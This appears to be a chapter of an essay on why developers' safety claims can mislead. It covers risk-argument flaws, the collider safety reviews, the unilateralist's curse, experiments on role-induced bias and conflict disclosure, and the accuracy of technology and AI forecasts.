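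### When the argument itself is wrong

A claim of one failure in a billion hours thus rests mostly on an argument, and arguments can contain mistakes. Ord and colleagues point out that a report which puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has really given the chance of the catastrophe if its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The total risk is

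P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

In their example, the report claims a risk of one in a billion, its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is sound and a catastrophe happens anyway is about 10⁻⁹, while the chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The table begins with this example and then varies the numbers.

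| Claimed risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |

The developer's claimed risk falls a thousandfold from the first row to the second, but the total hardly changes. Once the claimed risk is far below the chance that the analysts made a mistake, a reader learns more from asking how the analysts checked their work than from the claimed figure.

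Ord and colleagues based their estimate of the chance of a flaw partly on retractions. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that between 0.1% and 1% would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the top ones. Serious errors must be more common than that, since many never lead to a retraction, though physics may do better than medicine. Hospital errors are another clue, since staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1–2% of the time even though a life may depend on it.

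Besides mistakes in arithmetic, a safety estimate can contain errors in its model or in the theory behind it. In 1954 American weapon designers predicted that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat. The designers understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the decay of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. In other cases the theory is incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated from the planet's heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, at a time when nobody knew that radioactive decay was producing more heat inside it.

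Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw in a risk estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But when the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be only very slightly lower, while it could be much higher. They also argue that this reasoning would not forbid us to drop a pencil, even though no proof that doing so is harmless can be perfect. Nobody knows of any way in which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel.

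The weakest number in the calculation is the risk if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. In the last row of the table, a flaw would leave the risk at only one in a million, so the total is just twice the developer's claim. A fairly high value would have been right for the Therac-25, because its fault tree ignored software errors. The right value is much less clear for a danger that nobody has observed, and physicists faced this problem when they reviewed the safety of their own colliders.

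### The collider reviews

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that the collisions might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing "strange" quarks. If the strangelet were stable and negatively charged, it might attract and absorb ordinary nuclei until it had converted the whole planet. Brookhaven's director commissioned a review from four physicists, Jaffe, Busza and two colleagues. Their revised version, published later as *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concluded that well-established physics firmly excluded a catastrophe.

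They also had evidence that resembled a very long test. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Iron nuclei alone have hit iron nuclei on its surface about 10²⁸ times, while RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

The strength of the evidence from the Moon's survival depends on which natural collisions are treated as equivalent to RHIC's. The physicists' bound on the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's lifetime was 2 × 10⁻¹¹ if collisions of iron nuclei at lower energies count, but the Moon provides no bound if only nuclei as heavy as gold at RHIC's energy count. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, pointed out that RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might come out almost at rest. On the Moon, a fast nucleus hits a stationary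 one, so a strangelet could fly on at nearly the speed of light and break up before doing any harm.

They therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. If these collisions produced slow strangelets, the strangelets would end up inside new stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more supernovae than they do. This gave an upper bound on the risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years. But Jaffe and colleagues described a loophole in this argument too. A strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second, but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form, could be dangerous at RHIC without causing extra supernovae.

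In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent objected to how the reviewers had interpreted their bounds. He reports that the first version of the Brookhaven review said a bound of about one in 10,000 on the probability of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their bound was about two in a billion per year, and if the true risk were that high, running RHIC for that long would have a 63% chance of destroying the planet.

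These are strange mistakes for able physicists to make, and Kent guessed that the first came from confusion. The Moon's survival looks reassuring because it makes a high probability of catastrophe at RHIC almost impossible, but it does not exclude a probability of one in 10,000. On the reviewers' most cautious early assumptions, the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving even at that probability. (Requiring 95% confidence instead would make all the Moon bounds about three times weaker, as the rule of three implies.) This looks like fractionated expertise. The reviewers knew a great deal about strangelets, but deciding what margin is comfortable when the whole world is at stake was a different task, which they had probably seldom practised.

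Kent multiplied the bounds by the world's population, then about six billion. The bound of Dar and colleagues allowed up to 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious bound in the revised Brookhaven review allowed 60,000. He doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. According to Kent, De Rújula called the multiplication "absurd". The Brookhaven reviewers instead removed the reassuring descriptions, thanked Kent for his correspondence on risk analysis, and wrote that they did not attempt to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the government had approved RHIC based partly on the first version of their review, and he knew of no attempt to get approval again.

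Jaffe and colleagues' main defence was that their case had never depended on the cosmic-ray bounds. A catastrophe would require that strange matter be stable in bulk, that small lumps of it last long enough, that they be negatively charged, and that a collision produce one. Theory counts against each of these conditions. They wrote, "No limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions", and the assumptions that defeat the bounds do not make any of these conditions more likely.

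Kent did not dispute that the true risk was probably zero. He questioned the claim, made by several people, that the bounds were sufficient without the theory, and he seems to have been right. The theory is less reassuring if its arguments could all fail together. Jaffe and colleagues call several of these arguments independent, but the arguments draw on the same theory of quarks, and the reviewers concede that physicists can use it only imperfectly to make complicated predictions. Kent adds in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that normal scientific habits are a poor guide here, because researchers often ignore an idea with a 1% chance of being right, while even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarming when the error could end the world.

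The critics made mistakes too. Kent's own article overstated one of the Brookhaven bounds by a factor of two, and he corrected it only in 2015, after a reader queried the figure. In 2005, five years after RHIC started running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to notice if it had been destroyed. They used the ages of planets to adjust for this and put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² per year. A later reply, *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, claims that their adjustment contains "a fundamental error".

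Ord and colleagues rightly treat the gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found as a proven flaw in an important safety argument. But the corrected figure was lower than Dar and colleagues' two in a billion per year, so the argument's conclusion may still have been true.

Some people worried that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, might create dangerous black holes. Ord and colleagues praise the analysis that Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published in 2008 because its arguments back each other up. A mistake in one argument doesn't invalidate the others unless it affects them too. Several theories imply that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably keep its electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth. If it neither evaporated nor kept its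 charge, either it would grow too slowly to matter within the Earth's lifetime, or similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano put it at less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. No one can be that sure of having made no mistake. Even if the chance of a flaw in the argument were one in a billion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a billion, the risk from a flaw would be 10⁻¹⁸, far above Mangano's figure.

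Ord and colleagues did not think the LHC's safety report settled the question. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and only one argument in 10,000 of this quality is seriously flawed. The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument that it was. A physicist could answer that the chance is well below 0.15%, because a disaster would require several unlikely things to be true. But if the limit were one expected death, the chance would have to be below about one in 700,000, which is much harder to defend. Both colliders have since run for years without harm, but this is weak evidence, because it was almost certain to happen whether the risk was zero or one in 100,000.

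Kent wanted scientists and the public to agree on an acceptable bound before anyone knew what bound an experiment could meet. This would stop people from deciding that a margin is comfortable after they have seen it, though it would not prevent errors in the calculation.

### Which developer goes ahead

Suppose five developers are considering the same dangerous step, and each will take it if its own estimate of the risk is low enough. All five are honest, and none tends to overestimate or underestimate the risk. The developer with the lowest estimate is the most likely to go ahead, a problem that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If the errors in the five estimates are independent and normally distributed, the lowest estimate is on average about 1.16 standard deviations below the true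 risk.

Suppose five honest developers independently estimate the risk of a failure nobody has seen. If one standard deviation in their estimates is a factor of ten, which is modest for such a failure, the lowest estimate will typically be about a fifteenth of the true risk. If the true risk is one standard deviation above the acceptable limit, nobody should proceed, but a single developer would wrongly do so 16% of the time. The chance that at least one proceeds rises to 58% with five developers and 82% with ten. A similar effect occurs in auctions for oil drilling rights, where the winner is often the company that most overestimated the oil.

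If a developer wants to proceed after four competent rivals have looked at the same danger and held back, it can correct its judgment by treating their caution as evidence that it has underestimated the risk. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should share their evidence or defer to what the group as a whole would decide. In practice, a developer may not know what its rivals concluded, and they may have held back because of cost rather than danger.

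The five estimates are also unlikely to be fully independent, since developers read the same papers and hire from the same universities. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the lowest estimate falls only about 0.82 standard deviations below the truth on average. But shared errors push all five estimates in the same direction, so developers can't detect them by comparing their estimates.

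The curse works in the opposite direction when any one party can stop a project. If five regulators each hold a veto, the one with the highest estimate of the risk decides, so they will tend to block products that are safe enough.

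## Experiments on judgement when the judge has a stake

A developer with nothing to gain could make every mistake described so far. A stake may add errors that favour the product. It could tempt people to say things they privately doubt, or change what they believe through motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a wanted conclusion, often without noticing. Penalties for lying may deter statements people doubt, but they do little about a reassurance that the speaker sincerely believes.

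### Arguing a side

In a well-known series of experiments, pairs of students bargained over a lawsuit about a motorcycle accident. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 98 MBA students the same 27 pages of facts and testimony. They randomly assigned one student in each pair to be the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other to be the defendant. Before bargaining, both students guessed how much a judge who had read the same pages had awarded, and they earned a reward for a close guess. The actual award was $30,560. In the 26 pairs who received no further instructions, the plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by an average of $21,783.

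The students probably believed their guesses, because they acted on them at their own expense. Each side lost $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes without a settlement, and the final sums counted towards their grades. Across the whole experiment, the two guesses in a pair had differed by an average of $6,562 among the 39 pairs who settled and $41,800 among the ten who never did.

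In an earlier version, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) tested where the gap comes from by telling some students which side they were on before they read the case and others only afterwards. Students who knew their side while reading settled less often. Both groups had the same roles and incentives when they bargained, so bluffing cannot explain the difference. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and got largely similar results. A developer's engineers nearly always know whose product they are reading about, which puts them in the position of the students who learned their side first.

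People also quickly develop this bias when they argue for someone else. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned 391 law students to argue an insider-trading case or sit as justices in a classroom exercise. In most classes, the students had spent 40 minutes or less on the case. Over 50% of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with under 20% of those who had argued for the other side. The justices fell in between. In two of the six semesters, Spamann reminded half the students that he now wanted their opinion as "a neutral, sober observer", but the reminder had no detectable effect.

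Nobody knows the right prediction, but two groups that differ only by chance should agree on average, so a gap between them shows that at least one is biased. Studies of practising lawyers also find that they favour their own side, but these are harder to interpret because lawyers partly choose which side to work for. Engineers also partly choose their employers, and someone who joins a company because she already thinks its product is safe hasn't necessarily been biased by her salary.

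### Paying people to be impartial

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tried to separate what people say for a client from what they believe. They put 112 people into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each side, and gave everyone the same file about a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients on the company's value, then wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Anyone who came within $3 million of the $14 million figure set by eight professors of accounting and finance earned an extra $3.

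The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The gap is more than half the professors' figure and about 1.2 times the typical spread among agents on the same side. The buyers' agents estimated that their role had moved their private valuations by $130,000 on average, but those valuations averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In a second experiment with another 112 people, 57% of the agents bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% of the valuations were that close.

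How the agents were paid made no significant difference. Some received a flat $9, some a share of their client's gains, and some whatever future business the client chose to give them. With 56 agents spread over six conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. But even the agents on a flat fee, who had no financial reason to favour their clients, did so.

Because the bias persists when people no longer have a reason for it, Spamann prefers the neutral term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning". People may build a coherent story around the side they are arguing and be unable to take it apart afterwards. Moore and colleagues similarly suggest that arguments people make for a client come to mind more easily later. If they are right, taking away an engineer's shares and bonus would not be enough to make her neutral about a product she has spent three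 years defending in meetings.

The same researchers also gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for the others. The effect was modest, about 0.4 standard deviations, and the auditors' own valuations showed no significant difference between the groups. Neither age nor years of experience changed the results. The size of the effect is only a rough guide to real audits, because the clients were imaginary and no auditor stood to gain anything.

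### How a biased check produces a false pass

In a 1992 experiment, described in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people that a paper strip would test their saliva for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Some were told that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People who had been told that a blank strip meant they had the deficiency waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to test themselves again.

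Checking an unwelcome result is often sensible, since test equipment breaks and technicians make mistakes. But welcome results can be wrong for the same reasons, and people who check only the unwelcome ones will correct errors in one direction. Suppose a product that should fail has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the developer repeats the test after every failure and stops at the first pass, the chance of at least one pass in ten independent tries is

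1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

The developer may have run every test properly and found a plausible reason to distrust each failure. The table compares several rules, assuming a good product passes each test 95% of the time.

| Rule | Bad product passes | Good product passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 5% | 95% | 19 |
| Up to three tests, stopping at the first pass | 14% | over 99.9% | 7 |
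| Up to ten tests, stopping at the first pass | 40% | over 99.9% | 2.5 |
| Three tests, at least two passes needed | 0.7% | 99.3% | 137 |

A listener who starts with a 0.70 chance that the product is safe should move to 0.98 after it passes a single test, but only to 0.85 if the developer would have tried up to ten times. Repeating the test is not harmful in itself, since three tests catch far more bad products than one if the developer counts all three results. They catch far fewer if it stops at the first pass. A customer who sees only the pass needs to know how many attempts came before it, because a developer that published nine failures followed by a pass would persuade almost nobody.

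The arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent. Repeating a test will not hide a fault that appears every time. A product can pass by luck only if something varies between attempts, such as the unit taken off the production line, the operator, or the inputs to a program.

Choosing which tests to report can have the same effect as repeating one test. If a bad product has a 5% chance of passing each of ten different tests, a company that reports only the best result has the same 40% chance of reporting a pass. People can also choose in their own favour while believing they are being fair. Babcock and Loewenstein describe a field study of contract talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. The two sides argued about pay by comparing their district with similar ones, and each tended to count as similar the districts that helped its case. They could disagree sincerely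 because "similar" is open to interpretation, as is "representative" when a developer chooses the conditions for a test.

A developer can also reinterpret the target after seeing the results. Suppose a product may fail no more than once per 10,000 hours, and it fails three times in a 20,000-hour test. If its engineers decide that one of the failures was the operator's fault, the product meets the target. They may be right, but if the test had recorded only two failures, they would probably not have checked whether a third had been wrongly excluded. Targets stated in words leave even more room for interpretation. The auditors, for example, had to decide whether a company's figures complied with "generally accepted" principles, and their answers depended partly on whom they imagined working for.

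Having a stake also affects people's opinions about how strict rules should be. Medical Xpress (2012) reports a study in which physicians showed motivated bias when they assessed policies regulating their own conduct, and financial planners showed a similar but stronger bias. Loewenstein, one of the researchers, became interested in the question after hearing objections to a hospital's new policy on conflicts of interest. He wondered whether the objections would seem as ridiculous if the policy had concerned another field.

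Telling people about the bias does not seem to help. When Babcock and Loewenstein warned students about it, the students expected their opponents to be biased but apparently thought they were immune themselves. Asking people to argue against themselves worked better. In *Creating Convergence*, another 23 pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case before they guessed the judge's award. The two sides' guesses differed by an average of $4,676, compared with $21,783 in the other pairs, and 96% of the pairs settled, compared with 65% of the others. Babcock and colleagues say the bias disappeared, which is a little too strong, because with so few pairs the remaining gap could plausibly have been as large as $16,000. The exercise takes little effort and resembles Klein's premortem.

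A developer can also limit its own discretion by deciding before the first test how many attempts it will make, which tests count, and what result would be a failure. Kent's proposal for the colliders had the same purpose.

### What happens when the adviser discloses the conflict

Disclosure is a popular remedy for conflicts of interest because it requires little change. Advisers keep their stake, and listeners are expected to allow for it. In Crawford and Sobel's model, listeners do this correctly.

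Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested real listeners by asking them to guess the value of coins in jars. Advisers closely examined six jars, which held $18.16 on average, and wrote down a suggested value for each. The listeners, whom the researchers called estimators, saw the advice, looked at each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and guessed. They earned more for accurate guesses. Some of the 147 students played advisers who also earned more if the listener was accurate, while others played advisers who earned more if the listener guessed too high. In half of the groups with conflicted advisers, a note in large bold type just under the suggestion disclosed how the adviser was paid. The fullest results are in Cain's dissertation.

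| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by $4. With disclosure, the listeners discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but this difference was not statistically significant. Their errors grew, and their earnings fell from $1.59 to $1.25 a round, a drop just short of the usual threshold for significance.

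The researchers offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel free to exaggerate because the listener has been warned, an effect the researchers call moral licensing. Listeners are prone to anchoring. In another study in the dissertation, 112 students saw a figure 50% too high or too low before answering questions such as how many people live in the United States. Their answers shifted towards the figure. Telling them that it came from someone who wanted a high or low answer made no significant difference.

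In the coin-jar experiment, almost everyone underestimated the coins, so inflated advice sometimes brought a listener closer to the truth. When the conflict was disclosed, the average guess was almost exactly right, although individual guesses were further off than in the other conditions. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore therefore ran another experiment in which 261 people estimated the prices of four houses near their university. The listeners had detailed information about each house and kept the same adviser throughout. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed one $255,000. This time the listeners discounted conflicted advice significantly when they knew about the conflict. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, nevertheless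 conclude from their later studies that disclosure can hurt the people it is meant to protect.

The coin-jar experiment gives only weak evidence that a stake changes what people believe. Conflicted advisers privately valued the jars about a dollar higher than the others did, but with 67 advisers the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The conflicted advisers mostly seem to have known they were exaggerating, unlike the agents who valued a company for Moore and colleagues. This may be because a jar of coins leaves less room for interpretation than a company's prospects, or because the advisers only had to name a figure, while the agents had to take a client's side. If these explanations are right, a stake would distort a developer's beliefs most where the evidence is thin and its staff have argued for the product in public.

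Other researchers have repeated the result and found limits to it. Carnegie Mellon University describes an online version with 97 pairs, in which advisers told listeners how many dots on a grid were filled and again gave higher estimates after disclosing a conflict of interest. The same project, by Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein, also found that when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict, more of them avoided it if they would have to disclose it. A disclosure rule could therefore help even customers who ignore disclosures, although a developer can hardly avoid having a stake in its own product.

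*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three studies that found disclosure more helpful. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners received feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice, as did Sah when advisers worked under a professional norm of putting clients first.

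Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to identify. Koch and Schmidt, for instance, told advisers the narrow range in which the true value lay. Many advisers went outside it anyway, and feedback then revealed that they had lied. A doctor who overprescribes a drug made by a company that pays her, however, may sincerely think that her patients need it. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, so readers have some reason for caution, but they can check the objection against the experiments' designs. It matters most for estimates of rare failures, which nobody can show to be dishonest, and less for plain statements of fact. AECL's assurance that it knew of no other overexposures was either true or false when the company gave it, and a customer with access to the company's files could have punished a lie.

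Laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public have had mixed results. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) cites a study in which a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. Prescriptions fell for both generic and branded drugs, so it is hard to tell whether the law removed a bias towards particular companies or simply made doctors prescribe less. A federal disclosure law in 2012 hardly changed the average payment, but it led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors.

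### Whether reputation and liability discipline real firms

These experiments can't be used to estimate how biased a given company is, because companies differ from the students who took part. The incentive to be accurate in the company-valuation experiment was worth $3, whereas an accident could bring a manufacturer lawsuits, recalls and the loss of its customers, or even ruin it. A manufacturer also employs people to find faults. These differences could make its judgement better than a student's. But its staff also have far more to gain from a favourable answer, they have worked on the product for years, and most of their colleagues are on the same side.

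Deck and Tracy tested part of the developer's argument in a market where advisers with reputations competed for clients who wanted to know the value of coin jars. They conclude that this kind of competition may make mandatory disclosure unnecessary, and that disclosure can make matters worse. Their findings support the view that reputation restrains experts with a stake. This probably applies well to claims that customers can check, such as a car's fuel consumption, but it applies poorly to estimates of rare catastrophes, which customers almost never see tested.

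Liability has a further drawback. Writing down the weaknesses in one's own case was the remedy that worked best in the bargaining experiments, yet a manufacturer's lawyers may discourage it, because a plaintiff could use the list in court. (Randomised trials with working firms are rare, though economists have run one on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.)

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen risked legal liability and damage to its reputation when it audited Enron, an energy company whose reports overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars. Andersen did not correct or expose the errors. A court convicted the firm of obstructing justice, and it shut down, although the Supreme Court later overturned the conviction. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals in this position are often unaware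 of how far a conflict has compromised them. If so, fear of punishment gives them a reason to correct their judgement but does not help them notice that it needs correcting.

The 139 auditors in the experiment had all recently moved from Andersen to their new employer, and several worried that Andersen's collapse would reflect badly on them. They rejected nearly three-quarters of the accounts they saw, whereas auditors in practice approve the great majority. Moore and colleagues attribute this partly to the auditors' wariness and partly to having designed the cases to push the limits of acceptable practice. Andersen's collapse may well have made these auditors stricter with everyone, but they were still more lenient when they imagined that the company they were auditing had hired them.

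## How well experts have forecast technology

A developer's engineers may be biased by their stake in the product, but they could still be the best people to ask about its safety if they are good at forecasting their technology. Every safety claim involves some forecasting, because it depends on what the product will be able to do, how it will behave in use, and how long the remaining safety work will take. Researchers have checked many old expert forecasts against what happened. The best-known collection is of political forecasts.

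### Political experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking people who studied or advised on world affairs to put probabilities on future events. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, describes a typical question, in which an expert divided ten points among three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, above 3.25%, or in between. The project ran for almost 20 years so that Tetlock could compare the predictions with what happened.

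Each expert made forecasts about countries inside and outside their own field, so Tetlock could compare specialists with experts from other fields. He also compared both groups with undergraduates, random guessing, and simple rules such as assuming that events would occur as often as they had in the past. Specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields. Both groups did better than the undergraduates but had trouble beating the simple rules.

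In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reject the common view that this proves experts predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. They also report results more favorable to specialists. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged whether various national borders would change. By 2022 the researchers could score all these forecasts.

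They used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, the specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. On borders, the specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, which is no real difference.

The nuclear specialists overestimated the danger less than the other forecasters did, though the researchers had expected them to exaggerate it because alarm makes their field look important. The specialists gave Pakistan a 71% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power within 25 years, compared with the others' 51%, and Taiwan 1% compared with 7%. But only 15 people counted as nuclear specialists, and only three countries on the list changed status, so a few lucky judgements could account for much of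 the difference.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2024) discusses a suggestion by the political scientist Daniel Treisman that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so regular that everybody already knows them. A specialist can look for the certain materials, skills and political motives that nuclear weapons programmes need, while borders change for many different local reasons. Treisman's suggestion fits the conditions for skilled intuition that Kahneman and Klein set out.

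Engineers should predict much of their own work better than political experts predict politics, because they can test prototypes and partly control the result. But that control also gives them a stake that Tetlock's experts mostly lacked. The people who made the 25-year forecasts had no product to sell, and the researchers had promised them anonymity. Tetlock's results are therefore evidence about how far knowledge helps a fairly disinterested person predict a complicated world, but they can't show how well a company predicts its own product.

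### Old forecasts of new technology

Studies of technology forecasts give very different hit rates. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, compared forecasts made by different methods and over different periods. According to Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, that study counted a forecast as correct if the event came within 30% of the predicted waiting time, early or late. By that rule, 38–39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead were correct, compared with 14% of those looking further.

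Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when. They also found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early, which is evidence against the idea that forecasters always expect technology to arrive sooner than it does.

Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army's research laboratory, found much greater accuracy. They took 81 predictions about the military technology of 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology had passed its tests, gone on sale or entered at least experimental use anywhere in the world. The predictions had an average accuracy score of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1.

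Most of the gap between 14% and 76% could come from differences in how the studies scored predictions. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that a certain guided shell would exist by 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count that as a success. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because they required the shell to appear within seven and a half years of 2020. Kott and Perconti could raise their figure to 89% by asking only whether a prediction had pointed to a promising line of research.

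They were also generous elsewhere. When a source said a technology might be possible if research went well, they recorded a firm prediction that it would exist. They did not count important technologies that all five sources missed, and their judges worked for an organisation that develops such weapons. The result still has some value, but a score of 0.76 means little unless we know what an ordinary newspaper reader would have scored on the same list.

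Both studies found that forecasts about computing did better than most. Kott and Perconti's average was 0.87 for technologies that gather or handle information and 0.65 for those with physical effects. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel rate 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. The panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. Albright's explanation was that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. A developer who can point to such a trend deserves more trust than one who offers only a feeling, but a trend in what computers can do doesn't show how safely people will use them.

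*How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, reports looking for a large study of long-range forecasts that avoided such problems and finding none. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. For example, one from 1964 predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 without specifying a level of accuracy. Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were, and often had little reason to be careful because nobody planned to check their forecasts.

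### Predictions of human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions made since 1950 about when AI would match human abilities. They reduced each prediction to a single date and reported that experts' predictions looked the same as non-experts'. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 34% put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, compared with 39% of the 33 non-expert predictions. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

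But Grace (2016) found, in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, that the comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. The spreadsheet had no column for whether the person making a prediction was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument. Several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

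Armstrong then divided the predictions by occupation. Among people working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities), 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. Only 8% of the first group's predictions were for more than 75 years ahead, compared with 23% of the second's. The samples are small, and the figures measure optimism rather than accuracy. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become experts. If so, a developer's staff may be unusually hopeful about their technology even before the company pays them.

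### Promoters predicting their own projects

Armstrong and Sotala say that managers are often good at estimating how long a project will take if they aren't directly involved in it. They cite Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, who in 1994 asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Developers assessing their own products are more like the students than the uninvolved managers.

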